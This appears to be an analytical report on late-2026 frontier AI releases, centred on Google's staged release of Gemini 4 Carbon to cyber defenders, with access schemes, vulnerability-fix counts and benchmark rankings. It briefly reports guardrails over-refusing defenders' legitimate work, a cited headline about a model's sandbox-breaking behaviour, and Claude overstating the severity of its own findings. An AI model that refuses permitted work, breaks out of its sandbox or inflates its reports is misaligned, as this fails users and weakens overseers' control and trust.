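In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. OpenAI released Astra less than four months later. Either safeguards had improved a great deal or OpenAI was willing to accept more risk. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor.

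An OpenAI test from August gives some idea of what guardrails can do against plain requests. It asked models for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. These are the results in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026):

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters removed for approved defenders | 2.0% |
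| GPT-5.6-Cyber, a special model for approved defenders | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so the refusals of these requests must have come almost entirely from the model's training. This is good news for the public version, but the test doesn't show how the model responds when an attacker disguises the request. Google has not published a comparable test of Carbon's guardrails.

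Guardrails also hinder defenders. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Companies are trying to reduce these refusals. In early tests, Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as before, which is possible if the extra requests it now allows are harmless.

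Defenders kept some of their advantage when Carbon became public. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a separate "cyber-permissive" version that still requires Fairwind approval. Lasting access to a more permissive model is probably worth more to a security team than a thirteen-day head start.

Google doesn't seem to think defenders need a head start with every model either. Fairwind partners got the cyber version of Neon on 23 November, five days after the public got the ordinary version.

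### How do Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes compare?

All three companies give approved defenders more than the public gets, but they differ in whom they admit and how long they wait.

| Scheme | Who gets access | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Fairwind Program | Vetted organisations; a selection of them for Carbon | 13 days for Carbon |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | About 50 partners at first | At least 45 days for Mythos Preview |
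| OpenAI's Daybreak | Approved organisations and individuals | Apparently days for Astra |

Anthropic later let in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The 45 days run from Glasswing's launch on 7 April to 22 May, when Anthropic still had no date for a public release. Anthropic has a separate programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards.

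OpenAI's scheme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds special models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. An independent researcher can apply, which is an advantage over Fairwind. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and, since September, has required individuals to log in with a hardware security key.

Anthropic has published the most about results. Since May it has kept a public record of flaws that its models found in open-source software:

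| Date in 2026 | Findings | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 9 November | 37,966 | 217 |

From September to November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The May count of fixes comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later rows from VulnCheck's two analyses.

These totals make the scheme look worse than it was. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, but that includes flaws maintainers couldn't fix because nobody had reported them. In September, Anthropic's record listed about 2,300 findings as fixed or as reported and awaiting a fix, and the 202 fixes were 9% of those. The record is also incomplete. Garrity noticed that Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched at the time, more than twice the record's 202. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the record's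 total for November.

In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported a much larger number, at least 129,000 flaws verified by Glasswing. That figure probably includes flaws that partners found in their own software. It isn't evidence that the public is safer unless those flaws have been fixed.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Its Codex Security tool, which is separate from Daybreak's special models, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities by April, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI found over 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel and at least eight in other products, but in August it was still working with partners to fix them. At least one repair was complete, as Google had patched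 a serious flaw in V8.

### Objections to staged release

Small organisations and volunteer maintainers mostly don't get early access, though they often have the least time and money for security. Google can reply that when a large supplier fixes a flaw, its small customers are also protected if they install the fix. Any Google Cloud customer can also use Google's CodeMender agent, which has supported the ordinary version of Carbon since 11 November. OpenAI has offered free scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber* promises $10 million in credits to teams that protect open-source software and critical infrastructure. These offers are useful, but they don't provide the staff a small hospital needs to install patches.

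Letting a company decide who gets protection first is also uncomfortable. Google sells cloud services and sends Fairwind applicants to its cloud sales contacts, so it has a commercial reason to favour customers. A government or independent body could choose instead, but it might easily take longer than thirteen days. Some governments also have a conflict of interest because they attack other countries' systems. As a reasonable compromise, Google could keep choosing but publish its criteria and how many applicants it accepts and rejects from each sector.

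Restricting a model's release is also good advertising, because buyers take it as a sign that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. ExploitGym doesn't settle this, because it tests exploiting flaws, not finding them.

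Companies have a fair reason for some of the secrecy, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Garrity, another critic of the hype around Glasswing, still concludes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. A scheme can be useful as well as good publicity, but Google's publicity for Carbon's head start included no figures on repairs.

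The best-supported objection is that AI floods maintainers with reports. Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers asked it to slow down. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. Claude also overstates the severity of its findings. It rated 91.5% of one set as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

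Anthropic responds by having people check findings before reporting them. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, and confirmed 90.6% as real. But checking is slow, and thousands of possible flaws wait for review while other people may find them. It might be better to send fewer reports, each with a tested patch, and start with flaws that have a working exploit. Carbon should be good at this because it can help with both the exploit and the patch.

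### What would show that Carbon's head start worked?

By a rough estimate, Carbon's head start would have stopped attacks on about 0.3 flaws, or one for every three or four such launches. The estimate assumes that Carbon's early users found 1,000 real flaws and that, in line with the SEC-bench Pro scores, Argon would have found about 946 of them, leaving 54 that needed Carbon. If defenders fixed 40% of those 54 within thirteen days, they would have fixed about 22. Attackers have exploited 1.3% of AI-found flaws, which would be about 0.3 of the 22.

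The 1,000 and the 40% are invented, and the result could easily be too low. Attackers would probably exploit more flaws if they had Carbon themselves, and one flaw in a popular operating system can expose millions of people. The calculation also ignores the help Carbon gives in choosing which known flaws to fix first. But Google could replace most of the guesses with totals from its partners:

- how many serious flaws they confirmed with Carbon, and how many of those Argon had missed on the same code
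- how many they had fixed by 10 November, and how many users had installed the repairs 30 and 90 days later
- how many reports turned out to be false alarms or duplicates
- how many of the flaws attackers later tried to exploit in systems that nobody had patched

Google could also compare partners that got Carbon on the first day with similar ones that joined later. If the early group fixed more serious flaws before the public release and suffered fewer successful attacks afterwards, that would be good evidence that the head start helped. The evidence would be stronger if Google chose the order at random, because otherwise the first partners may be the ones with the best security teams.

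Google does not appear to have published any of these figures. The closest result is the Signal proof, which protects a real product but isn't a count of flaws that early users found and fixed. Google could release totals without naming any software. The details should follow, since the industry usually discloses a flaw within 90 days of finding it. For flaws that partners found on the last day of the head start, that period ends on 8 February 2027.

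## How did the launch fit into the competition with Anthropic and OpenAI?

Carbon put Google ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI on the Intelligence Index for twelve days, but the public couldn't use the model during that time. Anthropic retook first place with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before Google opened Carbon to paying customers. Carbon's ranking was still a big recovery for Google, whose best model had ranked tenth at the start of September.

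### Releases from September to November 2026

The table lists the three companies' main launches and omits some smaller models. The scores come from versions 5.0 and 5.0.1 of the index, whose scores differ by about a point.

| Date | Company | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | – |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | – |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organisations | 57 |
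| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | – |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected defenders | 50 |
| 13 October | Google | Argon, for paying users | 50 |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected defenders | 59 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| 10 November | Google | Carbon, for paying users | 60 |
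| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 62 and 57 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |

Two entries are calculated. Artificial Analysis reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 Sol had replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, which dates the older model to 22 September. The score of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its reported 5-point gain over GPT-6 Astra.

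When Google announced Carbon, its two closest rivals were Opus 5.5, released 36 days earlier, and GPT-6 Astra, released 55 days earlier. Those were long gaps given how quickly companies were releasing models that autumn.

### Google's position before Gemini 4

Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its Flash class of small, fast, cheap models. Its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that Google's website still listed it as "coming soon" in early September. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on Flash. Google appears to have skipped 3.5 Pro and gone straight to Gemini 4.

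Flash models are easier to improve because changing them takes less computing power, so several research teams can test ideas at once. Google also had less capacity to spare for large models. Its developer services were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and the company said its supply of computing power was constrained.

In July, Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) said Google "almost looked quiet" beside Anthropic and OpenAI. In early September, after a new Meta model passed all of Google's on the index, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted "gemini who?" on X.

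Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) drew on conversations with half a dozen current and former employees and reported that poor morale at Google DeepMind was contributing to the delays. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, reported that Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. It also named three researchers, including Noam Shazeer, who had left in a wave of departures to OpenAI and Anthropic.

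There is no good evidence that the change of chief executive made releases faster. Google had started its push on coding well before Gemini 4. Shao cites a report in The Information that by April Google had a special coding team, with co-founder Sergey Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved. That team seems a more likely cause of Gemini 4's gains in coding than a new chief executive, though nobody outside Google can separate their effects.

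Argon ended the slump, scoring 53 on the version of the index then in use. That was level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model above the Flash class. Artificial Analysis said Google was "back as one of the top three labs".

Gemini 4 also arrived much sooner than some forecasters expected. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* put the median date for general availability at 15 June 2027 and gave only a 10% chance of a release before 15 March. Argon reached paying users on 13 October 2026, and Carbon followed four weeks later. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket came closer, putting the chance of some Gemini 4 release by the end of October at 68%, according to MindStudio.

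### What was known about Carbon before the launch

The name Carbon appeared in the press almost three weeks before Google announced the model. Around 9 October, Hugh Langley of Business Insider reported that Google employees were testing a new Gemini 4 checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. They were using it in Jetski, an internal name for Antigravity, according to 爱范儿's *Gemini 4新模型曝光！内部口碑直逼Opus 5.5，谷歌已实现RSI？* (2026), a Chinese account of the story.

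Another Chinese account, *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？* (杨, 2026), reports more of the employees' views. One said Carbon felt like Opus 5.5 for coding but needed more testing. Another had found an early version of Argon closer to the older Claude Opus 5. Google declined to comment.

The comparison turned out to be fair. On launch day, Carbon came second to Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index.

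Google's internal names don't always match its public ones. The documents listed versions called Argon, Barium and Carbon, and the version that Google released as Argon was called "Barium-B" internally. The Carbon that employees tried may therefore have differed from the one Google launched. Even so, Google had a promising successor in use before the public could buy Argon.

### Twelve days in first place

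Carbon lost first place to Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Franzen reported the change and Carbon's public release in the same article on the morning of 10 November.

Carbon slipped twice more within nine days. GPT-6.2 Astra pushed it to third on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Google's own Neon pushed it to fourth the next day. Carbon appears to have still been fourth in early December.

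Of these losses, only the one to Fable 5.2 is clear-cut. Carbon trailed Fable by 5 points, GPT-6.2 Astra by 2 and Neon by 1, and a gap of less than about 2 to 3 points could easily be luck. Fable cost $26.54 per task, about 3.4 times Carbon's standard cost.

Carbon never led the index among models that anyone could buy. Opus 5.5, with 58 points, was the highest-scoring model on sale until 9 November. By the time Carbon went on sale, Fable 5.2 had overtaken it.

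A lead with a closed model still shows what a company can build, which matters to governments and to anyone forecasting progress. But the ranking compares one company's next product with its rivals' current ones. Anthropic was almost certainly testing Fable 5.2 when Google announced Carbon, since it launched the model twelve days later, but Artificial Analysis had not published a score for it.

Announcing early can make a company look further ahead than it is. Suppose two equally good companies each release a model every six weeks, taking turns, and each new model beats the last. If both announce their models on the day they go on sale, each company leads for three weeks at a time. If one starts announcing its models two weeks before they go on sale, it will lead for five weeks out of every six, without building anything better or sooner.

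Carbon was also Google's best model only briefly. Neon passed it on the index 21 days after Carbon's announcement and eight days after Carbon's public release. According to Artificial Analysis, Neon at its top effort setting cost about 17% less per task than Carbon at standard prices and took about 21 minutes instead of 36. One setting lower, it matched Carbon's score for less than half the cost.

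### Why did Google launch Carbon on 28 October?

The best-supported explanation for the launch's timing is a planned schedule. On its second-quarter earnings call, Google said it would start releasing new models and updates almost monthly, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. Carbon came exactly four weeks after Argon's announcement, and Pichai's launch-day joke about releasing models "periodically" referred to an earlier promise. The schedule explains why Google released something in late October, but not why it chose that exact day.

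Competition probably explains the plan. Aragon Research interpreted the monthly schedule as a response to OpenAI's and Anthropic's rapid releases, and in a memo Brin had urged staff to close Google's gap in agents. Google employees were also comparing Carbon with a Claude model. But no document or statement shows that Google chose 28 October in response to a particular launch.

Four of Google's seven launches in the table came the day after a launch by Anthropic or OpenAI: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon's announcement, Carbon's public release and Neon. If Google had picked weekdays at random, fewer than one of the seven would be expected to fall on such a day.

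This is weaker evidence than it looks. Carbon's announcement isn't one of the four, and patterns are easy to find in a list of dates after the fact. Including the rivals' smaller models would also make such coincidences more likely. If the pattern is real, it could also be because Anthropic and OpenAI hurried to release their models a day before a Google launch they expected.

Google announced Carbon one day after version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index came out. Artificial Analysis had said on 4 September that it had been working on version 5 for months, and Google's employees were already testing Carbon in early October. Both facts count against the suspicion that Google waited for a test that suited it.

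The new version of the index probably didn't favor Google's models either. Argon had tied with GPT-6 Astra on the old version but trailed it by 7 points on the new one, and on the day the new version came out, Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. If Carbon had beaten Argon by the same 9 points on the old version, it would have scored about 62, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

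Artificial Analysis may have done more than Google to cause the coincidence. It published Carbon's results on launch day, so it must have had access to the model beforehand. It had also held back earlier updates to keep the index stable during major launches. A firm that wants a stable index and knows a big model is coming has good reason to change its tests before the launch, not only after it. Still, this explanation rests mostly on the dates.

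Google's claim that AI helped to build its models is more about the speed of development than the timing of releases. Shao reports that, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google described loops of AI agents that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". If such loops shortened the work on Carbon, they would help explain how Google could keep to a monthly schedule. But when Google assessed Argon, it found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

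### How did investors, users and rivals react?

Investors don't seem to have visibly reacted to Carbon. In July, Axios reported that investors were questioning Google's standing in AI, just as the company's cash flow turned negative. Carbon's first place on the index might have reassured them, but press accounts of the launch don't appear to report any effect on Alphabet's share price.

Users liked Carbon's answers. It entered the overall ranking of Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, in first place in the week of 9 to 15 November. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives these ratings:

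| Model | Arena rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1526 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1522 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 1511 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 1507 |

Arena treats the top two as tied because the gap between them is within the margin of error. By the usual formula for such ratings, Carbon would win about 53% of votes against Opus 5.5, so most users would barely notice a difference. Fable 5.2 wasn't in the top eight, probably because it had just come out and Arena waits for enough votes before it lists a model.

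No OpenAI model was in the top eight with voters either, although GPT-6 Astra had been third on the Intelligence Index at Carbon's launch. Voters mostly judge single answers, while much of the index tests long jobs that agents do with tools. Argon was level with Carbon among voters but 9 points behind it on the index. People seem to have gained little from Carbon's extra ability on everyday questions, which fits Google's advice to keep using Argon for ordinary work.

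Carbon's main attraction for businesses was its price. It cost a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2 at launch rates and half as much at standard rates. OpenAI soon reduced that advantage by pricing GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and cutting the price of cached input, which makes up most of what an agent reads, by 60%.

After that release, no Google model was on what Artificial Analysis calls the Pareto frontier for cost, because each one, including Carbon, had a rival that scored at least as high and cost no more per task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored only 3 points below Carbon at roughly an eighth of Carbon's standard cost per task.

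Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have described its November releases as a response to Carbon. OpenAI could have cut its prices because of Carbon, Fable 5.2 or cheaper Chinese models, or because its own costs had fallen. Large models take months to prepare, so Anthropic can't have built Fable 5.2 in twelve days in response to Carbon, though Carbon might have affected the launch date.

Carbon gave Google a first place on the index, but Google chose Neon to reach more people. Google replaced Argon with Neon in the Gemini app, according to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026). Carbon had been available there only to subscribers on the most expensive plan.

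### Did the pace shorten safety testing?

There is no direct evidence that Google cut its safety testing short to keep up with rivals, though it had little time. FutureSearch assumed in its forecast that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, began on 21 July. If that is right, Google trained Gemini 4, tested it and announced Argon within 71 days. Google announced Carbon on day 99 and opened it to the public on day 112.

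Testing of the finished model had to fit into the time left after training. If training took 50 of the 71 days before Argon's announcement (the 50 is an invented figure), three weeks remained. Testers can start on unfinished versions, but they then have to check whether their results hold for the final one. Pre-training may also have begun before 21 July, since Aragon Research says only that it was under way at the time of the earnings call.

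According to press reports, Google employees were using a version of Carbon by about 9 October, 19 days before the launch and 32 days before the public release. Google's safety testers could have had it for at least that long. Google does not appear to have published when their work began or ended, and Carbon's model card came out well after the launch.

The restricted stage is the best evidence that Google did not simply rush Carbon to market. According to 爱范儿, Google had said it staged Argon's release to allow time for safety tests, outside evaluation and safeguards. During Carbon's thirteen-day wait, Google could not sell the model to most customers even though it was in first place. A company that cared only about beating its rivals would have been tempted to open Carbon to everyone immediately. But Google may also have waited because a slow model that uses a lot of tokens is hard to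 offer to everyone when computing power is short.
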